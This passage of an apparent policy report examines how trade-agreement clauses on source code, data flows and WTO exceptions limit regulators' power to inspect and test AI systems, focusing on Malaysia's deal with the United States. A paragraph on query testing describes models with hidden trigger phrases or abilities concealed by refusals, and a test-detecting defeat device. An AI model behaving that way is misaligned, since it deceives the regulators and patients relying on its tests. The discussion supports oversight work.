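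The claim that the exceptions are too narrow was stronger in 2022 than it is now. Irion wrote then that the exceptions served only case-by-case enforcement and that a law requiring conformity assessment would breach the clause. However, the UK–Ukraine agreement lets testing bodies see code, and Mahusin and Prilliadi report that the EU–Singapore agreement allows access for conformity assessment before release. Jones and colleagues call such drafting "significant progress" but find gaps in it. The UK–Ukraine text does not define a "designated conformity assessment body", so private auditors may not qualify. It also does not provide for workers' representatives or consumer groups seeking to examine a system before an employer or shop uses it, or for disputes that go to mediation instead of court.

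The best evidence on whether source-code clauses actually harm oversight comes from the EU's AI Act. While legislators were drafting it, trade officials asked them to narrow its rules on source-code access to fit the EU's agreement with the United Kingdom, according to a press report quoted in *Digital Trade Rulez*, from the newsletter Most Favoured Nation. A source-code clause can thus shape a law without a formal case, and no government is known to have brought one under such a clause. The Act, as adopted in 2024, still lets authorities see the code of a high-risk system if tests and documents are insufficient. The loss appears modest, since many regulators might have treated code as a last resort anyway.

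### Where Article 3.4 leaves model weights

*Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART)*, published by Malaysia's Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry, contains the broadest ban in the table. It bars Malaysia from requiring American companies to transfer or give access to a particular technology, a production process, source code "or other proprietary knowledge" as a condition for doing business. The main exception for regulators is much narrower than the ban, covering only source code and algorithms expressed in it, and only "for a specific investigation, inspection, examination, enforcement action, or judicial proceeding".

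The mismatch probably arose because the drafters combined two older rules. Investment chapters have long barred governments from forcing foreign investors to transfer technology or proprietary knowledge, while digital chapters have separate clauses on source code. Article 3.4 contains both bans but takes its exception for investigations from the source-code clauses.

Secret model weights come from training, so they are neither source code nor an algorithm expressed in it, but they fit the term "proprietary knowledge" well. On a plain reading, Malaysia may not demand them, and the exception for investigations does not apply to them because it covers only source code and such algorithms. If a developer has already published its weights, an inspector can download them.

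Training records are harder to classify. The words "other proprietary knowledge" follow a list of things that would help a recipient make the product, and lawyers often interpret a general phrase in light of the items before it. On that reading, the ban would cover detailed instructions for training the model but not a report on how many tumours it missed. Tech Policy Press compares a ban on access to source code with a ban on asking drug companies for their formulas and test data. If Article 3.4 protected everything that an American company keeps private, it could come close to imposing that second ban on Malaysia's medicines regulator, which neither government probably intended.

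Malaysia could also argue that the ban applies only to conditions for doing business. If a company could refuse to hand over its weights, pay a fine and keep selling, handing them over would not be such a condition. The United States could reply that this reading makes the exception for investigations almost pointless, although drafters sometimes add unnecessary exceptions for reassurance. A footnote recognises Malaysia's right to regulate in the public interest, but the drafters attached it to a neighbouring article on discrimination against American digital services.

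The agreement has no tribunal to hear these arguments, and Malaysia has not ratified it. The practical risk is that officials drafting an AI rule will avoid anything that might prompt a complaint from Washington.

### Four safety measures under Article 3.4

Suppose an American company sells a program for reading X-rays to private hospitals in Malaysia, and the health regulator is considering four measures. The table shows how each measure would probably fare if it covered source code, and if it covered secret weights and the detailed training recipe.

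| Measure | Source code | Secret weights and training recipe |
|---|---|---|
| Routine testing before release | Uncertain | Barred |
| Inquiry after an incident | Allowed, with safeguards against leaks | Probably barred if access is a condition of staying on the market |
| Compulsory deposit | Barred | Barred |
| Public register | Barred | Barred, but a summary is probably allowed |

**Routine testing.** The regulator could test the program on several thousand X-rays and count its mistakes without seeing any code. To review the code as well, it would have to rely on the exception for a "specific" examination. Examining one named product before approval might qualify, but a rule that every company must submit its code looks too general. Article 2.2 complicates the testing of scanners with built-in software, because it obliges Malaysia to admit, without further conformity assessment, American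 goods that meet US or international standards.

If the program misses tumours at three hospitals, a regulator investigating the failure can demand the source code. But the failure may have another cause, such as a training set with too few images from older scanners. The regulator would then have a right to the code but no clear right to the records that could explain the failure. This is the worst gap in Article 3.4, because access is most justified and least open to abuse in a specific inquiry into a known injury.

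**Compulsory deposit of weights.** A government might want a copy of every model's weights so that it could investigate later or keep hospitals running if the supplier withdrew. Article 3.4 clearly forbids requiring such a transfer as a condition of sale. There are exceptions for critical infrastructure and government purchases, so public hospitals could ask for a deposit in their contracts. Indonesia already requires suppliers of customised public-sector software to provide the source code or leave it with a third party. *Protecting procurement's AI gatekeeping role in domestic law, and trade agreements?* (Sanchez-Graells, 2022) argues that public buyers should be able to demand code for every purpose connected with a purchase. A national store of weights would attract thieves, so the trade rule may prevent a measure that would make dangerous models easier to steal.

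A company could list its program's purpose, known limits and a summary of test results in a public register without helping competitors much. Article 3.4 probably permits this, although it has no equivalent of the UK–Ukraine footnote on prose. The American proposal of 2019 would have threatened such a register more, because it covered descriptions of algorithms.

Bank regulators can demand more, because Article 3.4 does not apply to measures taken for "prudential reasons", such as protecting the soundness of financial institutions. Malaysia's central bank could therefore demand the weights of a loan-approval model if it considered the model a risk to the lender. The health regulator could not demand the weights of a cancer-detection model, even though nothing about the two systems justifies treating them differently.

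### What ASEAN, Singapore and Canada have agreed

It is not yet public whether the DEFA contains a source-code clause. JETRO discussed source-code protection in its briefing on the agreement, and European companies asked for it. The EU-ASEAN Business Council's *European Industry Recommendations on the ASEAN Digital Economy Framework Agreement (DEFA)* includes draft text with a source-code article in its data chapter. The council names DEPA, the CPTPP and RCEP as sources for that chapter, but DEPA and RCEP have no source-code clause, so the CPTPP was presumably the model for the article. Copying the CPTPP clause would be a mistake because it gives regulators no stated right to read code.

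Mahusin and Prilliadi propose a better version, which would keep the ban on forced disclosure but allow regulators to examine code before and after release, with safeguards. They also distinguish access, in which an official reads code under controlled conditions, from disclosure, which spreads it more widely. Treaties often ban both without distinguishing them, so an inspector who reads code on the company's premises and takes nothing away would still need an exception.

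A weak DEFA clause would change little for Brunei, Malaysia, Singapore and Vietnam, which already have the CPTPP's clause, or for Indonesia, which has a similar one in its agreement with Australia. It would matter most to members such as Laos and Cambodia, which may not yet know what access their regulators will need.

The EU–Singapore agreement, as Mahusin and Prilliadi describe it, comes closest to their proposal. Competition authorities may also obtain code under it. The agreement does not mention algorithms, and its ban and exception both concern source code, so it avoids the mismatch in Article 3.4.

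The EU and Canada concluded their digital trade agreement on 30 October 2026, less than eight months after launching negotiations. According to the European Commission's *EU and Canada conclude negotiations on a digital trade agreement* (2026), it covers data flows, electronic contracts and consumer protection, and lawyers still have to review the text. The announcement does not mention source code. Both sides have sought a source-code clause in other agreements, so one would be unsurprising here. For AI oversight, the exceptions to such a clause will matter more than whether the agreement includes one.

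### Rules on moving and storing data

Digital trade agreements often contain two rules on data. A free-flow rule obliges governments to let companies send data abroad for business. An anti-localisation rule stops governments from requiring companies to store or process data in the country. In the CPTPP, both rules allow restrictions for a legitimate public policy purpose if they are not discriminatory or a disguised barrier to trade. Mercurio and Yu warn that governments can abuse this flexibility, but without it they could not protect medical records.

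The EU has been more cautious about personal data, and generally expects the destination to protect it about as well as European law does. The US–Malaysia agreement has looser wording. Malaysia must ensure transfers "across trusted borders, with appropriate protections", but the article defines neither phrase. The DEFA's data rules are still unpublished, but techUK's note in Wired-Gov says Indonesia has kept the right to require customs declarations for digital imports.

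Free-flow rules, which protect companies' cross-border data transfers, can help AI regulators. A Cambodian agency without its own laboratory could hire a company in Singapore to test a diagnostic program on Cambodian scans. Developers could also train on images from several countries, which might reduce errors in patients who are poorly represented in a single country's data. But the rules do not require companies to send regulators anything.

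Data rules could hinder an investigation if the relevant logs are on a server abroad. A government might respond by requiring AI companies to keep their logs in the country, but an anti-localisation rule could forbid this unless an exception applied. The government could achieve much the same result by requiring companies to produce logs within a day, wherever they store them. For financial data, the USMCA bars governments from requiring local storage as long as their regulators have immediate and continuing access. AI agreements could include the same condition.

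Local storage does not guarantee access, because a company can encrypt its files and keep the key abroad. Some digital agreements also restrict demands for information about encryption. Jones and colleagues warn that AI developers could encrypt their systems to avoid scrutiny, though they have not studied those provisions in detail. *New Analysis of U.S.-Indonesia Trade Deal in Light of Repealed Tariffs*, from the campaign group Public Citizen, makes the broader claim that the deal would require Indonesia to eliminate privacy and accountability rules for large technology companies, but does not identify the clauses that would do so.

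### How much a regulator can learn by asking questions

Defenders of source-code clauses can reply that a regulator learns most about an AI system by using it. For example, a regulator can test whether a program misses tumours by running it on X-rays for which doctors already know the answer, without access to its code or weights. If the true miss rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no misses in *n* independent tumour cases is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance falls to about 5 per cent when *p* is 3/*n*, so if the program found all 3,000 tumours in a test, that would be good evidence that its miss rate is below 0.1 per cent.

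Testing a model on a sample of queries shows only how it behaves in cases like those in the sample. If a hidden phrase makes a model misbehave and it occurs once in a billion queries, a million random queries have only about a 0.1 per cent chance of including it. Examiners with the weights can search more efficiently by measuring which small changes to an input most affect the model's answer. They can also retrain the model slightly to see whether it has a dangerous ability that its refusals conceal. Neither method is certain to work, but a regulator that can only query the model cannot use either.

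The Volkswagen case gives some support to both sides. The cars' software detected the official test and lowered emissions during it, so the standard test missed the excess. Better tests, run on ordinary roads, first exposed it, and code analysis then showed how the software cheated. Regulators would do well to start by querying a system and to demand access to its internals when the results look suspicious or the possible harm is severe.

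Companies sometimes refuse even query access. Jones and colleagues report that developers often decide what external evaluators may test, and they cite Britain's experience with voluntary access as a reason to make it compulsory. Weak tests can also give the public unjustified confidence. A law requiring query access should be compatible with most source-code clauses. However, Article 3.4 bans compulsory access to "a particular technology", and an American company could argue that its model is one. That reading is probably wrong, because it would also threaten ordinary product testing, but Malaysia would be safer with an explicit exception.

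Jones and colleagues would prefer to remove source-code clauses and protect companies through trade-secret rules instead. If governments keep the clauses, they recommend a narrow definition of source code and a broad exception for regulation. Before it ratifies, Malaysia could seek a more modest change that adds model weights and training records to the exception for investigations and extends the exception to routine safety testing. This would close the main gaps. The existing safeguards against unauthorised disclosure could also cover the weights and records, so American companies would keep the clause's intended protection against copying.

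## When trade law allows a state to restrict unsafe AI

Source-code clauses limit what an inspector may demand to see. A regulator may want the stronger power to keep an AI system off the market until someone has tested it. WTO law can permit such a rule if the rule treats foreign companies fairly. Whether a particular rule is lawful depends on how the company delivers its AI and on what the country promised in trade agreements, often decades ago.

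### A testing rule, step by step

Suppose a country forbids foreign companies from selling AI services above a capability threshold unless an independent body has tested them. The threshold covers models that can break into a well-defended computer network without expert help. A separate law makes domestic companies pass the same test. A foreign company that sells its model by subscription refuses the test and persuades its government to bring a WTO complaint.

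The two governments would probably start by arguing over whether the model is a good or a service, because that decides whether the GATT or the GATS applies. The classification of generative AI is unresolved, according to *Generative AI in Cross-Border Trade*, but the doubt mainly concerns downloads. A model that customers query on the company's computers is a service on almost any reading, since the customer receives only answers. Software inside a hospital scanner falls under the goods rules along with the scanner. A downloaded file of weights could be either. The Appellate Body, the WTO's appeals tribunal, also held in 1990s disputes over magazines and bananas that one measure can fall under both agreements.

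This rule concerns subscriptions, so the GATS applies. Soprana, in a doctoral thesis on AI and trade law, finds that the GATS covers any AI-specific policy that affects trade in services.

A country owes foreign companies market access and national treatment only if it has listed the sector among its GATS commitments. Many lists date from the 1990s and do not mention AI, but tribunals have read old entries broadly. In 2009 the Appellate Body held that China's commitment on distributing sound recordings covered music sold over the internet. A tribunal would probably classify an AI service by what it does, so a general-purpose model might count as data processing and an X-ray reader as a medical service. If the country has made no commitment in the relevant sector, it may ban untested foreign services, or even all foreign services, as long as it doesn't favour one WTO member over another.

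If the regulating state did make a commitment, the complaining government could argue that the rule is effectively a quota. The GATS forbids limits on the number of suppliers in a committed sector, and a total ban counts as a quota of zero. A test that any company can take looks more like a quality requirement, which the GATS allows if officials administer it reasonably, objectively and impartially. But if the testing body had a two-year queue or turned away foreign applicants, the rule would work as a ban in practice.

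The duties of equal treatment apply only between "like" services, so the governments would also argue over whether tested and untested models are alike. Tribunals mainly ask whether two products compete for the same customers, but they can also consider whether one is more dangerous. In EC–Asbestos (2001), Canada challenged a French ban on asbestos. The Appellate Body held that the cancer risk was relevant to the comparison, and that Canada had not shown asbestos to be like the safer fibres that replace it.

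The asbestos ruling would give the country only limited help. Asbestos differs physically from its substitutes, whereas a tested model can differ from an untested one only in what people know about it. A tribunal would probably find the two models alike and then ask whether the rule puts foreign services at a disadvantage compared with domestic ones.

The separate law for domestic companies is a good answer to that. But in a country with no advanced AI developers, every model above the threshold would be foreign, so the test would apply only to foreign models. The country could not defend this difference in treatment by citing its safety purpose alone, because the Appellate Body decided in 2016 that purpose does not count at this stage under the GATS, so it would have to rely on an exception.

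### The rules for AI inside a product

If the same model ran inside a hospital scanner, the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) would also apply. It covers mandatory requirements for a product's characteristics, such as a maximum error rate, and the procedures for checking that the product meets them, such as a laboratory test.

Under Article 2.2 of the WTO Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, a technical regulation may not restrict trade more than necessary to achieve a legitimate objective, taking into account the risks of not achieving that objective. The listed objectives include national security, human health and the prevention of deceptive practices, and a government may invoke others. A tribunal considers how much the rule helps, how much it restricts trade and how serious the harm would be. It then compares the rule with any alternative that the complaining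 government proposes. For an AI medical scanner, the alternative might be a warning label or inspections after sale. The complaining government must show that its alternative would protect patients as well as the rule does.

A government can win under this legal test, as Australia did over its law requiring plain cigarette packets. Opponents proposed higher taxes and a higher minimum age for buying tobacco, but the tribunals found that they had not proved these alternatives would contribute as much to reducing smoking. Australia did not have to show that plain packets alone would cut smoking sharply. That is encouraging for governments that require AI tests, since a test may be only one of several safeguards. However, the final ruling came in 2020, about eight years after the first complaints, and an AI rule might be obsolete after a delay that long.

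Article 2.4 requires governments to base their regulations on relevant international standards unless these would be ineffective or inappropriate. If a regulation follows such a standard and pursues a listed objective, tribunals presume that it is not an unnecessary obstacle to trade, which gives regulators a strong reason to adopt existing standards. But the best-known AI standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how an organisation manages its AI and sets no threshold for a model's ability to attack computer networks, so for now a country would have to design much of its own test. If a later international standard is too lenient, the country could still argue that the standard would be ineffective.

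The TBT Agreement covers only goods, and the GATS has no full equivalent for services. The GATS drafters left detailed rules on technical standards and licensing to later negotiations, and only some members have since adopted such rules. A government planning a rule for scanners must normally notify other members while the rule is still a draft, so that they can comment. For AI sold by subscription, the GATS only requires governments to report important changes afterwards, in sectors where they have made commitments. Regulators of services therefore have more freedom, but without the legal protection that comes from following an international standard.

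A general AI law will often cover both goods and services. *Compatibility of emerging AI regulation with GATS and TBT* (Soprana, 2024) finds that the EU AI Act's bans on certain systems could conflict with both agreements.

### The general exceptions

A rule that breaches the GATT or the GATS can still be lawful if it passes the two-stage test in their general exceptions. First, the rule must pursue a listed aim, such as protecting life, health or public order, and have the required connection to that aim, which usually means being necessary to achieve it. Second, it must satisfy the article's opening paragraph, known as the chapeau, which forbids applying the rule in a way that discriminates arbitrarily or unjustifiably between countries where similar conditions prevail, or that disguises protectionism. The regulating government must prove that its rule passes both stages.

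US–Gambling shows how this works for online services. American laws prohibited companies from taking bets over the internet, and Antigua and Barbuda, a small economy with a large online betting industry, complained in 2003. The United States had made a commitment on "other recreational services" but said it never meant to include gambling. The Appellate Body ruled in 2005 that the commitment did include gambling and that the ban amounted to a quota of zero. But it accepted that the ban was necessary to protect public morals and public order, because online betting made fraud, money laundering and gambling by children easier. The United States lost at the second stage because another American law appeared to let domestic companies take online bets on horse races, and the government could not show that the ban applied equally to domestic and foreign companies.

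The gambling case suggests that a country can restrict a remote AI service to prevent serious harm, even if it carelessly opened the sector years earlier. Preventing attacks on hospitals and power stations should justify a restriction at least as easily as preventing online betting. But the country could still lose the case over one forgotten exemption for domestic companies.

The main lesson of US–Shrimp, a dispute over goods, is about how officials run a scheme. To protect sea turtles, the United States banned shrimp from countries that did not require fishing boats to use devices that let turtles escape from nets. India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained. In 1998 the Appellate Body accepted the aim but found that the United States had applied the ban unfairly. It had effectively required other governments to copy the American programme, given some countries around the Caribbean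 three years to adapt but other countries only four months, and seriously negotiated a turtle treaty only with countries in the Americas. Officials had also refused certification without giving exporters a proper opportunity to be heard.

The United States kept the ban but began to accept comparably effective programmes, and it opened talks with Asian governments. Malaysia challenged the revised scheme and lost in 2001.

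The AI testing rule should therefore accept a foreign test that detects the same dangers equally well. The testing body should also explain any refusal, allow appeals, and give companies from every country the same time to prepare. These steps would not lower the safety standard, but they would require staff who can judge whether a foreign test is equivalent.

### The security exception

A government might prefer to argue that dangerous AI threatens national security. The GATT and GATS both let a member take action that it "considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain circumstances, including supplying the military, dealing in nuclear materials, and "war or other emergency in international relations". For many years the United States argued that each government could decide for itself whether the exception applied.

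A panel, the WTO's tribunal of first instance, rejected that view in Russia–Traffic in Transit (2019). Russia had blocked goods travelling from Ukraine through its territory to Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan. The panel held that it could objectively review whether an emergency existed. It defined an emergency as armed conflict, latent conflict, heightened tension or crisis, or general instability in or around a state. Once an emergency exists, a government has wide freedom to define its security interests in good faith, and its measure need only be a plausible way to protect them. Russia won because its relations with Ukraine clearly met the definition of an emergency. Ukraine could now use the same reasoning to ban Russian AI services without testing any of them.

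The US steel rulings showed how the security exception applies in peacetime. In 2018 the United States imposed tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium, citing national security and global excess capacity. In December 2022, panels ruled for China, Norway, Switzerland and Türkiye. They found that an emergency in international relations had to be grave enough to affect how states deal with one another, and that excess capacity did not meet that test. Another panel soon rejected a US requirement to label goods from Hong Kong as made in China. It accepted that relations had worsened after Beijing's crackdown there, but not to the point of an emergency.

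Competition to build the best AI would therefore not justify a restriction on security grounds, nor would a general fear that a private company's model might cause an accident. A government would have a much stronger case if it had a credible warning that a hostile state was about to use a particular service to disable power stations. The further a situation is from armed conflict, the more precisely a government must explain which security interest is at stake.

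### Three changes to the testing rule

The table shows how a tribunal would probably treat the original rule and three variations if the country has made a commitment in the relevant service sector.

| Version of the rule | Likely breach | General exception | Security exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign and domestic companies pass the same test | Uncertain | Good prospects if the country accepts equivalent tests | Only in a grave crisis |
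| Domestic companies are exempt | National treatment | Probably fails at the second stage | Only in a grave crisis, and the exemption must fit the threat |
| Only one country's companies need the test | Most-favoured-nation treatment | Fails unless that country poses a different safety risk | Could succeed in war or a grave crisis |
| Scientists dispute the risk | Same as for the original rule | Possible with respected scientific support | Only in a grave crisis |

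An exemption for domestic companies would repeat the mistake in US–Gambling. Indonesia won a similar case about goods in 2012, after the United States banned clove cigarettes, which came mostly from Indonesia, but not menthol ones, which came mostly from American factories. A country could argue that its own developers already face close supervision, but it would then need to show that this supervision detects the same dangers as the test. If it does, there would be little reason to exempt those developers.

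A government takes a risk by naming one country in a restriction, even if it has made no commitment on the service concerned, because the duty to treat WTO members equally covers almost all services. A rule that exempted partners in Pax Silica would face the same objection. The government would do better to name the risk that worries it, such as a developer's home state being able to secretly order changes to a model, and to test every supplier for it. Companies from one country might still fail more often, but the rule would have a safety reason.

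Disputed science does not necessarily prevent a state from justifying a restriction. In EC–Asbestos, the Appellate Body said that a government may rely in good faith on "a divergent, but qualified and respected, opinion". *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies this reasoning to AI safety measures. It also argues that the precautionary principle, under which states may act before the evidence is complete, can help defend these measures, though it does not release states from their trade obligations.

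That argument works better for some AI risks than for others. If a model has broken into test networks, the government can point to measurements, even if scientists disagree about how often criminals would use the model. Respected researchers also worry that future systems will escape human control, but it is harder to show that a particular test would reduce that risk. A tribunal does not require certainty, but it needs some reason to think that the measure helps.

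### What governments say about each other's AI rules

No government has yet taken another country's AI safety law to a WTO tribunal. Governments instead argue about these laws in the committee that oversees the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT), where any member can raise a "specific trade concern" about another's rule, often while it is still a draft.

The EU notified its draft AI Act to the committee in November 2021, and China raised a concern the following March. China considered the definition of an AI system too broad and asked the EU to remove regulators' power to demand source code. It later questioned the testing procedures and the size of the fines. The EU replied that its definition followed the OECD's, that regulators would need a reasoned request to see code, and that the fines resembled those in its data protection law.

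The exchange had little visible effect on the AI Act. *Technical Dialogue or Political Statements?* (Lachmann, 2025) reports that China initially raised eight points and later shortened its list. The EU mostly explained its choices, and the final definition remained broad. The Act was central to Europe's image of itself as a regulator, so its representatives in Geneva had little freedom to bargain over it.

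Lachmann found 47 concerns about digital products in the committee's records up to mid-2025, more than half of them raised since 2020. China, the EU or the United States took part in all but one, while smaller developing countries rarely did. Some discussions had become a formality. By November 2025, members had raised concerns about China's cybersecurity law 26 times and its encryption law 27 times without persuading China to change either.

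Other evidence is more favourable to such discussions. The WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026) reports that members had fully or partly resolved 35 per cent of the 241 concerns they raised in the Goods Council between 1995 and May 2026. But these concerns mostly involved other kinds of product. In the TBT committee, members had formally recorded only 25 concerns as at least partly resolved by late 2025, and none of them were digital. Members do not have to report resolutions there, so the true number is probably higher.

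Still, the committee has helped to bring AI within the TBT rules. Governments used to object that digital matters fell outside an agreement on goods. The EU did not make that objection when China challenged the AI Act, although the Act also covers AI that is not part of any physical product. Members have also discussed AI in general sessions without accusing anyone of a breach. One of these sessions covered intangible digital products and how they change over time, according to eTrade for all's *Members discuss cybersecurity, intangible digital products, raise over 60 trade concerns*. Such changes complicate any testing rule, because a company may update its model a week after the test.

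### Appeals that nobody hears

WTO disputes used to end with a binding decision. After a panel ruled and any appeal was heard, members had to adopt the result unless all of them, including the winner, agreed not to. The Appellate Body needs three judges to hear an appeal, and the United States blocked new appointments until too few remained. Zhou's *China, EU join 19-member temporary global trade dispute system* reports that it stopped functioning on 11 December 2019. Since then, a government that loses before a panel can appeal to a tribunal with no judges, so the ruling never becomes binding. Trade lawyers call this appealing "into the void", and the United States blocked the steel rulings this way.

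On 24 November 2026, Colombia proposed on behalf of 132 members that the WTO start filling the vacancies on its Appellate Body. It was the group's 102nd attempt, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States refused again. It argues that the body created rights and obligations that members never agreed to, and says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

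Members are discussing reforms, including one that would end appeals into the void by abolishing appeals and making panel reports final. Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) describes the wider reform talks as having produced many ideas but, so far, little prospect of agreement. In October the United States cautioned the chair of the dispute settlement talks against reporting members' views from informal meetings, according to Trade β Blog's *Why is a top trade publication reporting on a months-old WTO meeting?* (2026).

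Some WTO members have set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Its members promise to send appeals in disputes among themselves to arbitrators drawn from a pool of ten, and to accept the result. It started in 2020 with 19 members. When Cambodia joined in September 2026, it reached 62 members, counting the EU and its 27 member states separately, and covered 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). China and Japan are members. The WTO's *Supporting the Rules-Based Multilateral Trading System* (2026) also lists Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Vietnam among the participants. The United States, Indonesia and Thailand have not joined.

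### Whether legality still matters

Suppose Malaysia adopted the testing rule. If China complained, Malaysia could not block an adverse ruling, because both governments have promised to accept an arbitrated appeal. If the United States complained and won before a panel, Malaysia could block the ruling by appealing to the WTO's non-functioning Appellate Body, and keep its rule. This would give Malaysia little practical protection, because the United States does not need a WTO ruling to impose tariffs.

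Brazil's current dispute with the United States shows that a legal argument may help little at first. The United States imposed additional duties of 25 per cent and 12.5 per cent on Brazilian goods after two Section 301 investigations. Brazil asked for a WTO panel in November, and the United States objected. A second request will succeed unless every WTO member, including Brazil, opposes it. But if Brazil wins, the United States can block adoption of the ruling by appealing to the Appellate Body, which cannot currently hear cases. Brazilian exporters will face the duties in the meantime.

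Enforcement was imperfect even when the appeals system worked. The United States did not open its market to Antigua's betting companies after losing in 2005. An arbitrator later allowed Antigua to retaliate by up to US$21 million a year, including by suspending protection of American copyrights, but Antigua is not known to have done so. In October 2026 the WTO was still receiving progress reports on eight rulings that the losing governments had not carried out.

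These examples are good evidence that WTO law rarely restrains a powerful government that has decided to ignore it, but they are weaker evidence about how ministries write ordinary regulations. Officials often check a draft against trade rules long before anyone threatens a complaint, and a country that exports widely has reasons to keep a reputation for following those rules. A ruling can also strengthen one side in negotiations before it becomes binding. China and Türkiye have repeatedly delayed adoption of a July 2026 panel report on Turkish measures against Chinese vehicles while they look for a settlement.

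WTO case law also matters outside the WTO because many preferential trade agreements copy the general exceptions of the GATT and GATS. Some of these agreements have working tribunals of their own, and an arbitrator there deciding whether an AI test was necessary would probably look to US–Gambling.

Malaysia's AI restrictions, if lawful, would therefore be best protected against complaints from other MPIA members, including China, and least protected against pressure from the United States. This is a serious limitation because American companies supply many of the most capable models. A lawful rule would still make it easier for Malaysia to win support from other governments.

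### Whether AI needs its own exception

Some scholars think the existing rules can handle AI. *Artificial Intelligence and Trade* (2021) argues that governments should regulate foreign AI so that it is "locally responsible", and rejects the claim that AI should be exempt from trade law. Shang and Du, in *Disciplining Artificial Intelligence Policies*, describe WTO law as both a sword and a shield, since a government can use it to challenge another's AI policy or to defend its own. The cases largely support the view that existing rules can handle AI. The general exceptions list broad aims rather than technologies, so they could cover online gambling even though negotiators wrote them before it was a significant industry. The measures that failed often did so because they imposed unequal treatment that safety did not require.

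Critics reply that a government can use the general exceptions only after being accused of a breach, and must then justify its measure. In 2015 Public Citizen, a campaign group, counted only one success in 44 attempts. Some of the failed measures were protectionist and others, like the shrimp ban, needed only to be administered fairly, so the count does not show that 43 sound safety rules failed. But a small country with few trade lawyers may reasonably see this record as a reason not to regulate.

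Bot Populi, a website on digital policy, argues that the security exception is too narrow for military AI, which governments also use outside wartime. Its summary gives too little weight to the words "other emergency in international relations", which the Russia ruling interpreted to include latent conflict. But it is right that the exception doesn't cover ordinary peacetime risks. This gap matters less because governments can use other exceptions, such as defending a rule against AI-enabled attacks on hospitals under those for life and public order.

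The division between goods and services is harder to fix through interpretation. *AI, Job Displacement, and the WTO* argues that this division cannot deal with technology that affects many industries at once. The article is about jobs, but the point also applies to safety, because the same model is subject to different legal tests when it is built into a scanner and when it is sold by subscription. A new exception would not fix this by itself. Governments would also need to extend to services something like the TBT Agreement's rules on standards and advance notice.

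A broad exception for AI could let governments exempt any measure by calling it AI safety, and so shut out foreign competitors without testing any systems. An explicit exception might also lead tribunals to infer that older agreements, which lack one, do not cover AI.

A narrower clause could confirm that preventing serious harm from AI counts as protecting life and public order, while keeping the ban on arbitrary discrimination. Regulators would probably win that argument without the clause, but not having to make it could matter to a ministry deciding whether to act. Adopting the clause at the WTO would normally require consensus among members, so governments are more likely to agree on it in a digital economy agreement. The clause would then protect a testing rule only against complaints under that agreement, and a government outside it could still complain at the WTO.

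## Trade penalties and recognised testing as tools for AI safety

Legal permission to test AI has little effect if a government has no incentive to use it. Trade agreements could provide that incentive by giving companies from countries with sound safety rules easier access to foreign customers, or by restricting access for the rest. In *How can governments tap on trade agreements to drive AI safety*, Sutthivana, Anukoonwattaka and Duval of ESCAP make the general case for using trade agreements to promote AI safety. They consider the WTO the logical place to coordinate AI rules, but say it is so slow that governments see preferential agreements as a more immediate solution. They warn that without coordination, national rules will diverge and AI systems will work together less well.

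Trade agreements could be useful for AI safety because many already exist, they can be binding, and many have committees that meet regularly. They also let governments bargain across issues, so a minister who would refuse an AI testing requirement on its own might accept it in return for lower tariffs on car parts. But Sutthivana and colleagues concede that existing AI clauses are weak, so their case is about what trade agreements could do for safety.

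### One test for several markets

Under mutual recognition, each state accepts the other's conformity assessment. Suppose Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand each require a US$200,000 test of software that reads X-rays. Without mutual recognition, a company that wants to sell in all three pays US$600,000 for what may be nearly the same test.

To avoid this, the three governments first agree which products to cover and what a test report must contain. An accreditation body then checks that laboratories are competent, and each government names the laboratories it vouches for. The company has its software tested once, in Singapore, and sends the report to the Malaysian and Thai regulators, who accept it as if their own laboratories had written it. The countries can keep different safety requirements, because a laboratory in Singapore can also test against Thai requirements. ASEAN members have had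 such an arrangement for electrical and electronic equipment since 2002.

The company saves up to US$400,000, but companies can make such savings only if their country has a test worth recognising. Mutual recognition therefore rewards governments for building laboratories, without requiring them to threaten anyone with tariffs.

However, using one test instead of three reduces safety. If each laboratory has a 10 per cent chance of missing a dangerous fault, and their errors are independent, all three will miss it only 0.1 per cent of the time. Real laboratories use similar methods and tend to miss the same faults, so duplicate testing helps less than this, but it still has some value. Governments could require a single, more thorough test, which might cost US$300,000 and still save the company money.

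Companies may also take their software to the most lenient laboratory on the list. A good agreement would therefore tie each certificate to a specific version of the model, require regulators to tell each other about accidents, and let any of them suspend recognition of a laboratory that performs badly. No trade agreement is known to do this for safety tests of general-purpose models. Few countries require such tests, and mutual recognition can only apply to requirements that already exist.

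### Malaysia's one-way acceptance of American tests

Article 2.2 of the unratified US–Malaysia agreement resembles mutual recognition but works in only one direction. Malaysia must accept, without retesting, American goods that meet US or international standards or have passed US or international testing procedures. The text published by The American Presidency Project contains no matching promise by the United States, so a Malaysian scanner maker must still satisfy American regulators in full.

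Malaysia must also treat American testing bodies at least as well as its own, and remove "duplicative or unnecessary testing" that undermines reciprocity. For goods that need no independent test in the United States, Malaysia must "facilitate the acceptance of U.S. compliance procedures", which can be as simple as a declaration by the manufacturer. If American rules let a company declare that its own AI-controlled warehouse robot complies, Malaysia would have to make it easier to rely on that declaration. Malaysia may therefore be less able to require testing when the United States requires less of it. If no American rule covers the AI inside a product, Malaysia could argue that the product has nothing to comply with, so Malaysia may run its own test.

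Accepting foreign approvals is often sensible. A health regulator with few engineers may protect patients better by relying on a larger agency than by running a poor test itself. A regulator that does this voluntarily can stop if the larger agency lowers its standards, but under a treaty commitment, stopping would be a breach. Article 2.2 also gives Malaysia no right to see American test reports or to be told about accidents. The article covers only goods, so Malaysia could still test a model sold by subscription.

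### Certifying countries instead of companies

The most detailed proposal for enforcing AI safety through trade comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. Two of its twelve authors worked at Microsoft. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify countries, leaving each government to supervise its own companies. The scheme would work in stages:

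1. The organisation agrees minimum safety standards with regulators and companies.
2. Each government writes the standards into law. It might license models trained with more than 10^24 calculations, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips.
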